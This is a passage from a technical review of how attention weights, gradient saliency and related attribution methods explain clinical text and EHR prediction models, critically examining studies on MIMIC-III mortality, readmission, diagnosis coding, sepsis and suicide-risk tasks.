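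Across the 20 summaries, the words that appeared most often in LIME's top ten included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. Miok and colleagues treat these as uninformative, but the model could have used some of them. MIMIC notes contain underscores where the curators removed identifying details, and "Your" probably comes from the instructions given to patients. Either could be related to the length of a stay. Mu and Chen's work on mortality models suggests formatting can change a prediction, so deleting the underscores would be a better test than judging them by eye.

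Miok and colleagues also wrote a short artificial note about a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and made 500 versions of it by masking random words. The model predicted a long stay for 86 of them with a probability above 0.75. One of these read, in part, "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease." The model's confidence may have been reasonable, since that version still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin. The complete note was also unusual for a model trained only on patients with kidney stones.

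The finding affects LIME and gradients differently. LIME fits its scores to the model's output on notes with words removed, so if that output is unreliable, the explanation is too. A gradient is computed on the intact note, which avoids this problem. But testing a gradient ranking by deletion does require removing words, and if the model stays confident whatever is missing, the test can make a good ranking look bad.

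## Gradients compared with attention weights on medical text

Deletion tests are slow on long notes, but attention weights require no computation beyond the prediction itself. Researchers working on medical text have often presented these weights as explanations. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) report in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that most studies of diagnosis coding did so without comparing attention with any other method.

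Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Most of the experiments used LSTMs with one attention layer just before the output, so each word had a single weight. In one negative film review, the attention fell on "waste". Moving it to other words, mainly "was", left the model's score at 0.01.

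### Five clinical prediction tasks

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) applied both tests to hospital notes. Three tasks used MIMIC-III: predicting readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care, predicting death within a year, and *phenotyping*, or identifying which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. The other two tasks were to predict readmission for complications, using records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital.

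The attention layer sat on top of an LSTM that read the notes in both directions, a convolutional network, or a *projection* encoder. The projection encoder transformed each word's embedding without information from neighbouring words.

They compared attention with gradients using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that about 69% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In the table, a range covers the two outcome classes, and the last three columns give the LSTM's AUROC.

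| Task | τ, LSTM | τ, projection | No attention | Learned attention | Fixed word weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

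The correlation was statistically significant in every note, but in long texts even a weak correlation can be significant. With 2,000 words, a τ of 0.03 would pass the usual test. τ also gives every pair of words equal weight. A 2,000-word note has about two million pairs, and the ten highest-ranked words take part in only 1% of them. Two methods could therefore agree on the whole top ten and still have a low τ, or have a high τ and share few of their top words.

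For the second condition, Jain and colleagues shuffled each note's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within a small tolerance. With all three encoders, most predictions hardly changed. For one MIMIC-III note that mentioned respiratory failure and a tracheostomy, the model's output was 0.694 with the original weights and 0.699 with very different ones.

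The output depends on a weighted average over positions, so the weights make little difference if every position contributes nearly the same value. That is likely in an LSTM, where the vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding text. But changing the attention weights usually had little effect on the projection encoder's predictions too, although those weights agreed fairly well with gradients, so agreement with gradients evidently doesn't guarantee that the weights affect predictions.

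For the last column of the table, Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to word counts and used the absolute size of each word's coefficient as a fixed value to set the LSTM's attention weights at test time. AUROC fell by at most 0.05, and for knee surgery it rose. The logistic regression alone did about as well as the LSTM with attention, at 0.70 against 0.71 for readmission. Much of the usable information in these notes therefore seems to lie in which words occur, regardless of context. This gives mild support to summarising a model as a ranking of words, although the ranking here came from the logistic regression rather than the LSTM and involved no gradients.

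### What the gradient score measured

For the gradient score in these comparisons, Jain and Wallace took the absolute derivative of the output with respect to a word's presence at its position. This equals the absolute value of gradient × input, not a gradient norm. They held the attention weights constant while differentiating, so the score leaves out any effect a word has by changing its own attention weight. The clinical study followed the same procedure.

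These choices affect how much agreement to expect. In the one-layer model, the score used here reduces to $\alpha_i |v_i|$, so it contains the attention weight as a factor, as the gradient norm does. The projection encoder has nearly this form, so some of its agreement with attention is built in. In an LSTM, the attention weight applies to a position whose vector already mixes many words, while the gradient is taken with respect to a single input word. The gap between the two τ columns may reflect how much mixing happens before the attention layer more than how well attention explains the model's predictions.

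Low agreement also doesn't show which measure is wrong. In the three-word note, "patient" has the highest attention weight, but its gradient × input score is zero when attention is held constant. Deleting "patient" has less effect than deleting either of the other words, but the effect is still substantial, so neither measure is right about it.

Judging attention weights against gradients assumes that gradients measure influence correctly, which is the point in question. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are insufficient by themselves and also compared attention with the effect of deleting words. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries: recognising diabetes, and telling chronic from acute anemia. On these tasks, the LSTM's attention correlated with gradients at τ = 0.38 to 0.47 and with deletion at τ = 0.38 to 0.44. Across their datasets, deletion agreed better with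 gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

That result favours gradients over attention for these LSTMs if influence means the effect of deleting one word. The support is weaker than two independent measurements would give, because gradient × input itself estimates the effect of removing one word's vector. Both measures also miss evidence that appears more than once in a note, as it often does in copied notes. The study of five clinical tasks reports only the comparison with gradients, so its low correlations do not show whether attention or the gradient score was inaccurate.

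### The reply to "Attention is not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention might be one of several explanations. The average film review in their data has 179 words, and 179 values can be weighted in many ways that give the same total.

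They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, so attention helped somewhat on the clinical tasks. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped those tasks as unsuitable for the debate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight more models from different random starts. For patients without diabetes, attention patterns varied a lot between these models, so they gave less weight to the very different patterns Jain and Wallace had found by searching for them. This variation supports their case against the search, but it is a problem for a doctor reading the highlights, who would see different words depending on the random start.

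In their most direct test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. For comparison, the researchers trained an adversary, a complete LSTM that had to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The figures are F1 scores.

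| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were much more useful than the adversary's, which suggests that they were not arbitrary. For anemia, the adversary's weights were just as useful, so the original objection still holds for one of the two clinical tasks. The test measures whether the weights pick out words that help a different network, but a word can be informative about diabetes even if removing it would not change the LSTM's own prediction.

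### Stigmatizing words in intensive-care notes

In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined both attention and influence for stigmatizing terms, such as "noncompliant", "abuser" and "combative", which they took from earlier medical research. They trained a transformer from scratch on MIMIC-III notes to predict death in intensive care. About 21% of the notes contained at least one of these terms.

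Stigmatizing words had an average attention weight of 0.00308. Liu and colleagues compared this with 0.000486 (1/2,058), the weight each word would get under uniform attention in a note of average length, 2,058 words. They concluded that stigmatizing words drew over six times the average attention and diluted the attention left for other words. But with 2.29 such words per note, their combined share is only about 0.7%, so they could dilute the attention to other words only slightly.

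The factor of six is also doubtful, because the uniform share depends on the length of the text. Two notes of 100 and 4,016 words, for example, have an average length of 2,058 words. Uniform attention would give each word 0.01 in the short note and 0.00025 in the long one, so a word that appears once in each would average 0.0051, more than the stigmatizing words received. Liu and colleagues also cut long notes into segments. If the model computed attention within segments of 512 words, for instance, the uniform share would be 0.00195 and the ratio would drop to 1.6. Comparing the stigmatizing words with other words in the same segments would avoid both problems.

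Liu and colleagues' masking experiments are more informative. One note described a patient who had fallen down some steps and lost consciousness, and ended "When he aroused he was very combative." The patient later died. The model predicted a mortality risk of 48.23%, just under the 50% threshold. They then masked each word of the last sentence, one at a time. Masking "combative" raised the predicted risk to 59.76%, and masking "aroused" lowered it to 27.19%. Masking any of the other five words changed it by at most 3.7 percentage points.

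On the logit scale, the influence of "aroused" is about +0.91 and that of "combative" about −0.47. Liu and colleagues ranked the words by how far masking lowered the risk, which puts "combative" last, although it comes second by size of change. They treat the word as misleading noise, and in this case it did push the prediction the wrong way. But "combative" describes a patient who is awake and strong enough to resist, so the model may have learned a real association with survival.

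Removing stigmatizing words from all the notes that contained them raised recall only from 73.46% to 73.82%. For patients who died, recall rose from 57.26% to 58.33%. Removing the same number of other words at random left overall recall at 73.43%, averaged over 100 runs, so the small gain was probably not just due to shorter text. But recall is a blunt measure of influence, because it changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The words could shift many individual predictions, as "combative" did, with little effect on recall.

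Liu and colleagues did not compute gradients. With one backward pass per note, they could have scored every word and compared stigmatizing words with ordinary words from the same notes. Large gradient norms for the stigmatizing words would have been weak evidence that individual predictions changed more than the recall figure showed, while small norms would have been some evidence that the attention weights overstated the words' role. They would still have needed masking to confirm either result, but they could have concentrated on the notes with the largest norms. Gradient × input would also have let them estimate the direction of each word's effect and check it against the measured +0.91 and −0.47.

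Gradients would not have shown the study's most troubling result. Adding the sentence "Pt is an African American" to the note lowered the predicted risk from 48.23% to 32.36%, while adding "Pt is a Caucasian" left it almost unchanged. With "combative" masked, adding the first sentence raised the risk from 59.76% to 63.62%. The added sentence has no gradient or attention weight in the original note, so neither measure can show its effect there or how that effect would depend on another word.

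### Attention and SHAP in a stroke model

Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, tested attention as an explanation on hospital data without notes. Their transformer used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient with a hemorrhagic stroke would die in the next six days. Its inputs were seven vital signs, measured hourly, and 196 other values such as laboratory results and age. After balancing deaths and survivors, they had 614 stays from MIMIC-III.

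They replaced the features that each method ranked highest with random values. The model's AUROC fell by 0.36 with attention's rankings and by 0.40 with SHAP's. The predicted probability also fell further with SHAP, by 0.29 against 0.25, though attention did better on a third measure. Attention also did better when they replaced the lowest-ranked features, with practically no change on any measure, while replacing those ranked lowest by SHAP lowered the probability by 0.07.

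Feng and colleagues conclude that attention surpasses SHAP, but they rely partly on SHAP's removal scores for other models, and these scores aren't comparable across models. Their results for the transformer itself are mixed, and they report no margins of error. The design also favoured attention, because the model encoded each laboratory value separately before the attention layer, much as the projection encoder treats words. The weight for creatinine therefore applied to creatinine alone. In a transformer that reads notes, each position's vector includes information from many other words by the last layer.

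### Diagnosis coding and evidence marked by people

In diagnosis coding, researchers can compare attention and gradients with the evidence in *MDACE* (2023), a dataset of 302 MIMIC-III admissions in which professional coders highlighted the text that justified each code. Edin and colleagues trained a model with a BERT-type encoder and a final layer in which every diagnosis code has its own attention weights over the note. They trained it from ten random starts and tested it on 61 discharge summaries.

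Their gradient score is the unsigned version of gradient × input that Russo and colleagues used. They also proposed a combination, *AttInGrad*, that multiplies this score by the attention weight:

$$s_{ji} = a_{ji}\,\lVert e_i \odot g_{ji} \rVert_2$$

Here $a_{ji}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ for code $j$, $g_{ji}$ is the gradient of that code's output, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. A token needs a reasonably high value on both measures to rank near the top.

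The table gives averages for the standard model. F1 measures overlap with the coders' highlights. Comprehensiveness is the share of the model's output lost when Edin and colleagues masked the top tokens (at most 100), so higher is better. Sufficiency is the share lost when they kept only those tokens, so lower is better.

| Score | F1 (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
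| Attention, final layer | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Gradient and embedding, L2 | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Attention matched the coders' highlights more closely than gradients did, and masking its top tokens hurt the prediction more. But keeping only the tokens chosen by gradients preserved more of the prediction, so each method did better on one of the two faithfulness tests. Combining them improved on attention alone on all three measures. Edin and colleagues did not test the plain gradient norm.

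Attention's F1 also varied more across the ten random starts, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points against 1.2 for the gradient score. The main cause seems to be tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks, which make up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Attention did worse when more of these tokens ranked in its top five, with a correlation of −0.89 for F1 and −0.86 for comprehensiveness.

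Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding words at these positions, and that the final layer collects it there. Training doesn't penalise the choice of position, so it could differ from one random start to the next. If so, a high weight on a full stop accurately shows where the final layer gets its information, but doesn't reliably show which words led to the prediction. Setting the scores of such tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%, closing most of the gap to AttInGrad, but barely changed the F1 of the gradient score.

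In a second experiment, Edin and colleagues trained the model to put its attention on the coders' highlights. Attention became more plausible, with its F1 rising to 42.2%, but its sufficiency worsened from 0.29 to 0.42. The gradient score's F1 hardly changed, going from 31.6% to 32.0%. The researchers suspect that the extra training mostly repaired the attention weights and did little to change which words the model relied on.

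Overlap with the human highlights shouldn't be used to choose between attention and gradients. For one of the ten trained models, Edin and colleagues also measured influence directly by masking each token in turn and ranking tokens by the change in output. This ranking had an F1 of 32.9%, against 38.3% for attention and 31.3% for the gradient score, so judging by the highlights would favor attention over the direct measurement of influence. The coders also marked only as much text as they needed to justify a code, so a method that highlights a second mention of hypertension may score lower for it.

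AttInGrad again ranked first (41.5%), followed by attention (36.4%) and the gradient score (32.0%), when Edin and colleagues retrained the models without *MDACE* notes and tested them on 242 summaries. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) later examined the released models on the original 61 summaries. With the best model, AttInGrad found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. Some of its other choices were drugs, such as "acyclovir" for shingles, which a coder wouldn't accept as the main evidence but which the model may well have used. The study is not an independent replication, because it used the same models and data and did not compare attention with gradients again.

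The good results for attention probably don't carry over to BioClinicalBERT. A standard BioClinicalBERT classifier has no final layer with separate attention weights for each outcome, only the 144 attention mechanisms inside the encoder. One way to combine them is attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers. It had by far the lowest F1 in the table apart from random scores.

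### What agreement and disagreement imply

Kendall's τ makes it possible to say exactly how much follows from comparing two rankings. Let $D$ be the share of word pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, which is $(1-\tau)/2$ if there are no ties. Let $A$ be the attention ranking, $G$ the gradient ranking and $R$ a reference, such as the ranking by deletion. Then

$$|D(A,R) - D(G,R)| \;\le\; D(A,G) \;\le\; D(A,R) + D(G,R)$$

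because any pair on which $A$ and $G$ differ must be wrong in one of them.

For readmission with the LSTM, τ was about 0.37, so $D(A,G)$ is about 0.315. Whatever the reference ranking, the error rates of attention and gradients must add up to at least about 31.5%, so at least one of them puts about 16% or more of the pairs in the wrong order. This bound doesn't show which ranking is worse, and both could have much higher error rates.

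For phenotyping with the projection encoder, τ was 0.89 and $D(A,G)$ was 0.055, so the error rates of the two rankings differ by at most 5.5 percentage points. If a deletion test showed one ranking to be accurate, the other would be nearly as accurate. Without such a test, both could be equally wrong, as can happen in the one-layer model.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates well with measures of importance, and asked whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even for these tasks.

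Disagreement between gradients and attention weights can at least help a researcher choose which words to examine. The encoder may store information at a full stop that has high attention and a small gradient. A drug name with low attention and a large gradient may affect the prediction through other positions. Masking the 20 words on which the rankings differ most and 20 random words from the same note, one at a time, takes 40 forward passes, compared with 2,058 for masking every word of an average note in Liu and colleagues' data.

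## Gradient saliency in clinical prediction studies

In *Deep EHR*, Liu, Zhang and Razavian (2018) tried the gradient norm on an unusually large collection of notes and abandoned it. The collection held more than 15 million notes on over a million patients of NYU Langone Hospital, of whom about 300,000 met the criteria for modelling. Their networks used a year of notes to predict whether heart failure, kidney failure or stroke would first appear in a six-month window starting three months later. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.900 for heart failure.

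To highlight words, Liu and colleagues took the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word's embedding, computed its norm and divided by the number of times the word occurred. Without the division, padding (filler tokens that bring every record to the same length) scored high only because there was so much of it. Records averaged about 1,300 words and most of the networks took 3,000 tokens, so over half of a typical input was padding. Even after the correction, they found the saliency map too noisy to interpret.

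The correction may have added noise. If the study had computed a gradient for each position, every padding token would have had its own small score, and the number of padding tokens would not have mattered. The study probably used the gradient for a whole row of the embedding table, which sums the gradients from all of a word's occurrences, and these can cancel out. If "pain" occurs twice, with gradients (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), the average of their norms is 0.3, but the corrected score is 0.

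### Was the gradient noisy, or the model?

Liu and colleagues preferred a second method, which suits their convolutional network. That network has 768 filters, each of which looks for a pattern of one to three words and passes on only its strongest response in the whole record. In the simplest version, the logit is

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the strongest response of filter $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The *log-odds method* gives each phrase the sum of $w_k m_k$ over the filters for which it produced the strongest response. The resulting map highlighted "coronary" and "fibrillation", among other words.

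For a filter that reads single words, the response to word $i$ is $u_k \cdot e_i + c_k$, where $u_k$ and $c_k$ are fixed after training. The gradient at that word is the sum of $w_k u_k$ over the filters it wins, so it does not depend on the size of the response $m_k$. Suppose that "fibrillation" wins one filter with a response of 4 and "clinic" wins another with a response of 0.1, and that both filters have a weight of 0.5 and equally long vectors $u_k$. The two words contribute 2 and 0.05 to the logit, but their gradient norms are equal. In a record of 1,300 words, dozens may win a filter with a tiny response, and the norm would highlight them as strongly as the words that determine the prediction.

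So if the map came from the convolutional network, the score probably caused much of the noise. Liu and colleagues don't report which network they used for the map, and the network may have been partly responsible. They noticed many weak negative predictors for each disease and suspected that these adjusted the baseline. A faithful map of such a network would look speckled, and a tidier one would leave out some of what the network used. They judged the maps by eye. Masking the top 20 words from each method and measuring the change in the logit would have been a fairer comparison, and they list masking as future work.

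The log-odds scores sum to the logit, apart from a constant, but deleting a phrase doesn't lower the logit by that phrase's score, because the phrase with the next-highest activation for each filter replaces it. If a clinician has copied "atrial fibrillation" into five notes, deleting one copy may not change the logit.

Anatomical terms, heart drugs such as furosemide, and risk factors such as smoking ranked near the top when log-odds scores were averaged over test patients who developed heart failure. "Daughter" also ranked fairly high. The scores did not show why, so Liu and colleagues checked the notes and found that the word usually described a daughter bringing the patient to an appointment, which they took to be a sign of age and poor health. If "daughter" stands in for age, its score should shrink in a network that also receives the patient's age, which would be easy to test.

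### A favourable verdict on short radiology reports

Aydin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Medical Multimodal Classifiers Under Low Data Situations*, used a very similar score but concluded the opposite, that gradients gave proper explanations. Their network classified chest X-rays and the accompanying reports as normal or abnormal. For each word, they summed the squares of the gradient's 300 entries and normalised the results. In the one report they display, "degenerative" scores 0.72 in a sentence about changes of the spine.

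The task was much easier to explain because the reports averaged only 27 words, about a fiftieth of the length of a *Deep EHR* record. A radiology report also states the abnormality outright, whereas a note written months before a first stroke can contain only hints. Squaring the norms also increases the contrast between words, since a word with three times its neighbour's norm gets nine times the score. The highlights would therefore have looked crisper than a map of plain norms even with an identical network.

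Aydin and colleagues describe the scores as percentages of the overall effect, but gradient norms don't divide a prediction into shares. In the paper's example, one word scores 0.4 in one sentence and 0.8 in another sentence of the same document, which would add up to 120%.

They did not check whether deleting "degenerative" would make the network classify the report as normal. The text network was also not very accurate. It classified 75% of unseen reports from one hospital correctly and 76% from another, while calling every report abnormal would have scored about 60%. It reached 88% on its training reports, so it had partly memorised them. A single example, whether a sensible highlight from such a network or a speckled map, is weak evidence about whether the method works.

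### Finding a diagnosis that the notes give away

Gradient results are more convincing when they lead to something researchers can check without gradients. Sushil and colleagues, who built the artificial sepsis documents described earlier, also trained LSTMs on real MIMIC-III notes to recognise patients with a diagnosis code for sepsis. They scored phrases of up to four words by their average gradient × input and kept the 50 highest-scoring phrases in each note. From these they chose the 5,000 phrases with the largest total scores over all the training notes, ignoring sign. They then used a separate program to learn if-then rules that reproduced the network's predictions from the phrase scores.

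For discharge summaries, the first rule predicted sepsis whenever "sepsis major surgical" had a high positive score, and it matched the network's prediction on all 209 training notes to which it applied. The phrase probably joins the end of the patient's chief complaint to the start of the next heading, "major surgical or invasive procedure". The network had learned to rely on the name of the disease. Word counts support this: 70% of the septic patients' summaries mention sepsis, compared with only 13% of the others. A model meant to recognise sepsis from its signs should be retrained with those mentions removed.

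The method worked less well when the diagnosis was less obvious. In the other notes, only 17% of septic cases and 6% of the rest mentioned sepsis. For these notes, 196 rules matched the network's predictions with an F1 of 77.3%, compared with 16 rules and 97.9% for the discharge summaries. Rules based only on which phrases occurred in the discharge summaries reached just 61.7%, with 825 rules. However, this comparison is biased towards gradients, because the phrase scores are gradients for the class that the network predicted and so carry some information about the answer that the rules were supposed to reproduce.

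### Word lists for deaths in intensive care

Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Multimodal Transformer*, used integrated gradients to produce word lists for a whole group of patients. They fine-tuned ClinicalBERT to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, then scored every token in the notes of 3,107 test stays. The lists describe this notes-only model, which had an AUROC of 0.851. The paper's recommended model, which also uses measurements such as heart rate, reached 0.877 and may weigh the words differently.

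They pooled the scores in two ways. For a word cloud, they used the top-10 count described earlier, which favours words that occur in many notes. For a table, they ranked tokens by integrated-gradients value, and a clinician sorted these into meaningful indicators, unclear tokens, and headers or common words. "Pain" came first among the indicators, followed by "pulmonary", "respiratory", "vent", "cough" and "pneumonia". The table ranks 20 tokens of each kind separately, so it doesn't show how many headers ranked above "pain" in the original list.

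Lyu and colleagues removed numbers and all tokens of one or two characters to make the lists readable. This filter deletes "no", probably the most important short word in a clinical note. It also removes pieces of longer words. The tokenizer splits "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube) into "ex", "##tub" and "##ated", where "##" marks the continuation of a word, and the filter removes "ex". The other two pieces rank first and third among the unclear tokens, so some of the model's strongest evidence may have been about breathing tubes, in a form that no clinician could read. Joining the pieces before ranking would have prevented this.

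The direction of each effect is also unclear. Integrated gradients produces signed values, but Lyu and colleagues interpret a high value only as importance. "Clear", which ranks ninth among the indicators, may come from phrases such as "lungs clear". That would be a good sign, but a reader can't tell whether the model treated it as one. "Care" is more ambiguous, because it occurs in "withdrawal of care", in "response to care" and in the heading "plan of care". Lyu and colleagues point this out, and add that "crackles" and "not crackles" describe opposite findings in the lungs.

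They proposed handling negation with NegEx, a program that finds negated phrases using fixed rules. *Deep EHR* had already built NegEx into its model. It tagged every negated word and reversed the sign of the word's embedding, which raised the convolutional network's AUROC for heart failure from 0.854 to 0.867. For one record that listed "no transient ischemic attack or stroke symptoms", the tags lowered the predicted probability of a stroke from 0.86 to 0.33, and the patient did not have a stroke. Tagging would also help a vocabulary ranking, since "stroke" and negated "stroke" could have separate entries.

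### Attribution layer by layer in a large model

By 2026, researchers were computing gradients for models hundreds of times the size of BERT. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* includes saliency maps for Llama-3.1-70B, a generative model with 80 layers. Instead of clinical notes, the researchers used a public table of diabetes risk factors, writing out each patient's eight values as text and asking the model to answer HIGH or LOW. They display maps for one high-risk patient.

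The score, *gradient × activation*, works like gradient × input but uses a layer's output vector at each position instead of the embedding. After the first layer, attribution was scattered over words such as "diabetes", "pregnancies", "glucose" and "148", the patient's glucose reading. By the 30th layer, both the highlighted tokens and their strength had changed. After the last layer, almost no attribution remained.

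The empty map at the end is a consequence of the model's design, and it would appear for any patient. A generative model predicts the next word from the vector at the final position alone. After the last layer, positions no longer exchange information, so the vectors at all the other positions can't affect the answer and their gradients are exactly zero. The final position scores practically zero too. Before computing the logits, Llama divides the final vector $h$ by its own root mean square, so multiplying $h$ by a positive number leaves the target $S$ almost unchanged:

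$$S(c\,h) \approx S(h) \;\text{ for } c > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h} \approx 0$$

This is the same collapse that Ali and colleagues found at BERT's normalisation layers. A Llama with random weights would produce the same blank map, so the map contains no information about how the model assesses diabetes.

The change in the middle is more interesting but easy to misread, because at the 30th layer the vector at "148" can already contain information from all the text before it, including the word "glucose". Its score applies to whatever the model has stored at that position, which may have little to do with the number. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the vectors at the final position, and from about the 32nd layer these could predict the model's answer almost perfectly. Much of the relevant information had evidently reached the final position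 by then, so the scores elsewhere should fade well before the last layer. A vocabulary ranking should use the embeddings, because each vector there still belongs to one token.

When the researchers added a sentence stating that missing a case of diabetes was exactly as costly as a false alarm, the attributions of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", shifted from HIGH towards LOW. The model's answers moved in the same direction, and the log-odds of HIGH fell by a median of 1.125 over all 768 patients. But mentioning costs shouldn't make a high glucose reading more reassuring. Either the model responds to the number differently under the second prompt, or the gradient is misleading because it measures the slope at only one point. Replacing 148 with 100 under both prompts would show which.

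### When the predictor has no usable gradient

Researchers can have a model's weights and still lack a useful gradient. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) used the notes of 4,584 American veterans who died by suicide and 22,657 similar veterans who did not. The researchers ran each note through BioClinicalBERT or one of two models for longer texts, Clinical Longformer and Clinical BigBird, and averaged the final vectors of all the words into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict suicide from that list, and concluded that gradient methods did not apply.

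The averaging is not the obstacle, since an average has a perfectly good slope. The trees are. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is number 212 above 0.3?", and its output stays constant until an answer changes, when it jumps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, every word in the note then has a gradient of zero. Integrated gradients fails as well, because it averages slopes and misses the jumps. ("Gradient-boosted" refers to how the training program builds the trees, one after another, to correct earlier errors.)

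Levy and colleagues used a workaround. They applied SHAP to find which of the 768 numbers mattered most to the trees, then scored each word by how far its vector differed from the note's average on those numbers. There is some logic to this. If $\bar{e}$ is the average of $n$ word vectors and the other vectors stay fixed, removing word $i$ changes the average by

$$-\frac{e_i - \bar{e}}{n-1}$$

A word's distance from the average therefore shows how far removing it would move the input to the trees, but not whether the input would cross any threshold. In a 500-word note, the input moves by only 1/499 of that distance, so removing even a top-ranked word may not change the prediction at all.

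The pooled lists, of 40 words each, differ a good deal:

| Language model | First five words | Rank of "suicide" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | harm, minute, done, thought, suicide | 5 |
| BioClinicalBERT | blood, shift, minute, assessment, assistance | 33 |
| Clinical BigBird | call, name, note, veteran, time | not listed |

Only nine words appear on all three lists, among them "any", "name" and "patient". Levy and colleagues write that the most influential terms consistently reflected clinically important themes such as suicide attempts, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the BigBird list. The differences between the lists don't all come from the models. The researchers interpreted only the best language model for each combination of risk level and time period, so the lists also cover different patients.

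The predictions were also weak. The best AUROC using text alone was 0.644. BioClinicalBERT was the best of the three in two settings, but in one of those it scored 0.523, barely above chance. A list of the words that influenced such a predictor mostly shows what it got wrong. Replacing the trees with a single linear layer would have made it possible to compute ordinary gradients, though it might have reduced accuracy.

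### Attributing predictions to concepts

Mu and Chen kept the gradient but changed what it scores. Their mortality models, described earlier, split the internal vector at each token into a small number of active features out of 8,192, and a language model gave each feature a name. The score of feature $j$ for a note is

$$A_j = \sum_t c_{tj}\,(g_t \cdot d_j)$$

Here $c_{tj}$ is the strength of the feature at token $t$, $d_j$ is the direction in which the feature moves the internal vector, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that vector. This is gradient × input with features in place of embedding coordinates. The change removes one of the method's main weaknesses, which is that an embedding of zeros corresponds to no word, because a feature strength of zero means that the feature is absent.

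Mu and Chen checked the estimates for about 180 features in each of 30 notes by removing each feature in turn and rerunning the rest of the model. The estimated and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.976, far better than anything reported for gradients and whole words. The estimated sizes were less accurate, with an average error of 38% relative to the typical effect. The ranking is probably good partly because the features come from the later layers, so little of the network lies between them and the logit. Removing one feature is also a smaller change than swapping a word. The method took about six minutes to score all the test notes, whereas exact removal would need a separate run for every feature in every note.

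That test supports the features' scores but not the labels given to them. In the main results, the features that push towards death include palliative care (+0.18 on average), a flare-up of chronic lung disease (+0.15) and metastatic cancer (+0.04), and the strongest feature pushing the other way is walking independently (−0.29). The longer list in the appendix is less reassuring. Its highest-scoring feature towards death, at +0.21, is a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a normal finding. Another, at +0.09, represents improvement in the patient's condition. Both score higher than metastatic cancer, but the main results omit them.

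The appendix also describes the lung disease feature differently, as worsening or new symptoms of any kind. The feature's sample text mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and reads like advice to a patient about when to call the doctor. The model may have responded to standard discharge instructions, while a reader of the main results would believe it had recognised lung disease. Word rankings avoid this particular error because they list words that were in the note, such as "worsening".

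Features have an advantage over words when a word has several uses. Features depend on context, so "withdrawal of care" and "plan of care" can activate different features, whereas a vocabulary ranking combines both uses of "care" into one score. But averaging a feature's score over the notes in which it is active causes the same problem for rare features that a vocabulary ranking has with rare words.

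### Why the method needs the model's weights

Backpropagation requires the model's weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass. In the diabetes study, Llama ran on two data-centre processors, and small pieces of code attached to each layer recorded those values. Closed models offered over the internet normally return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely words. Customers can't estimate the gradient by slightly changing an embedding either, because the service accepts only words and converts them to vectors internally.

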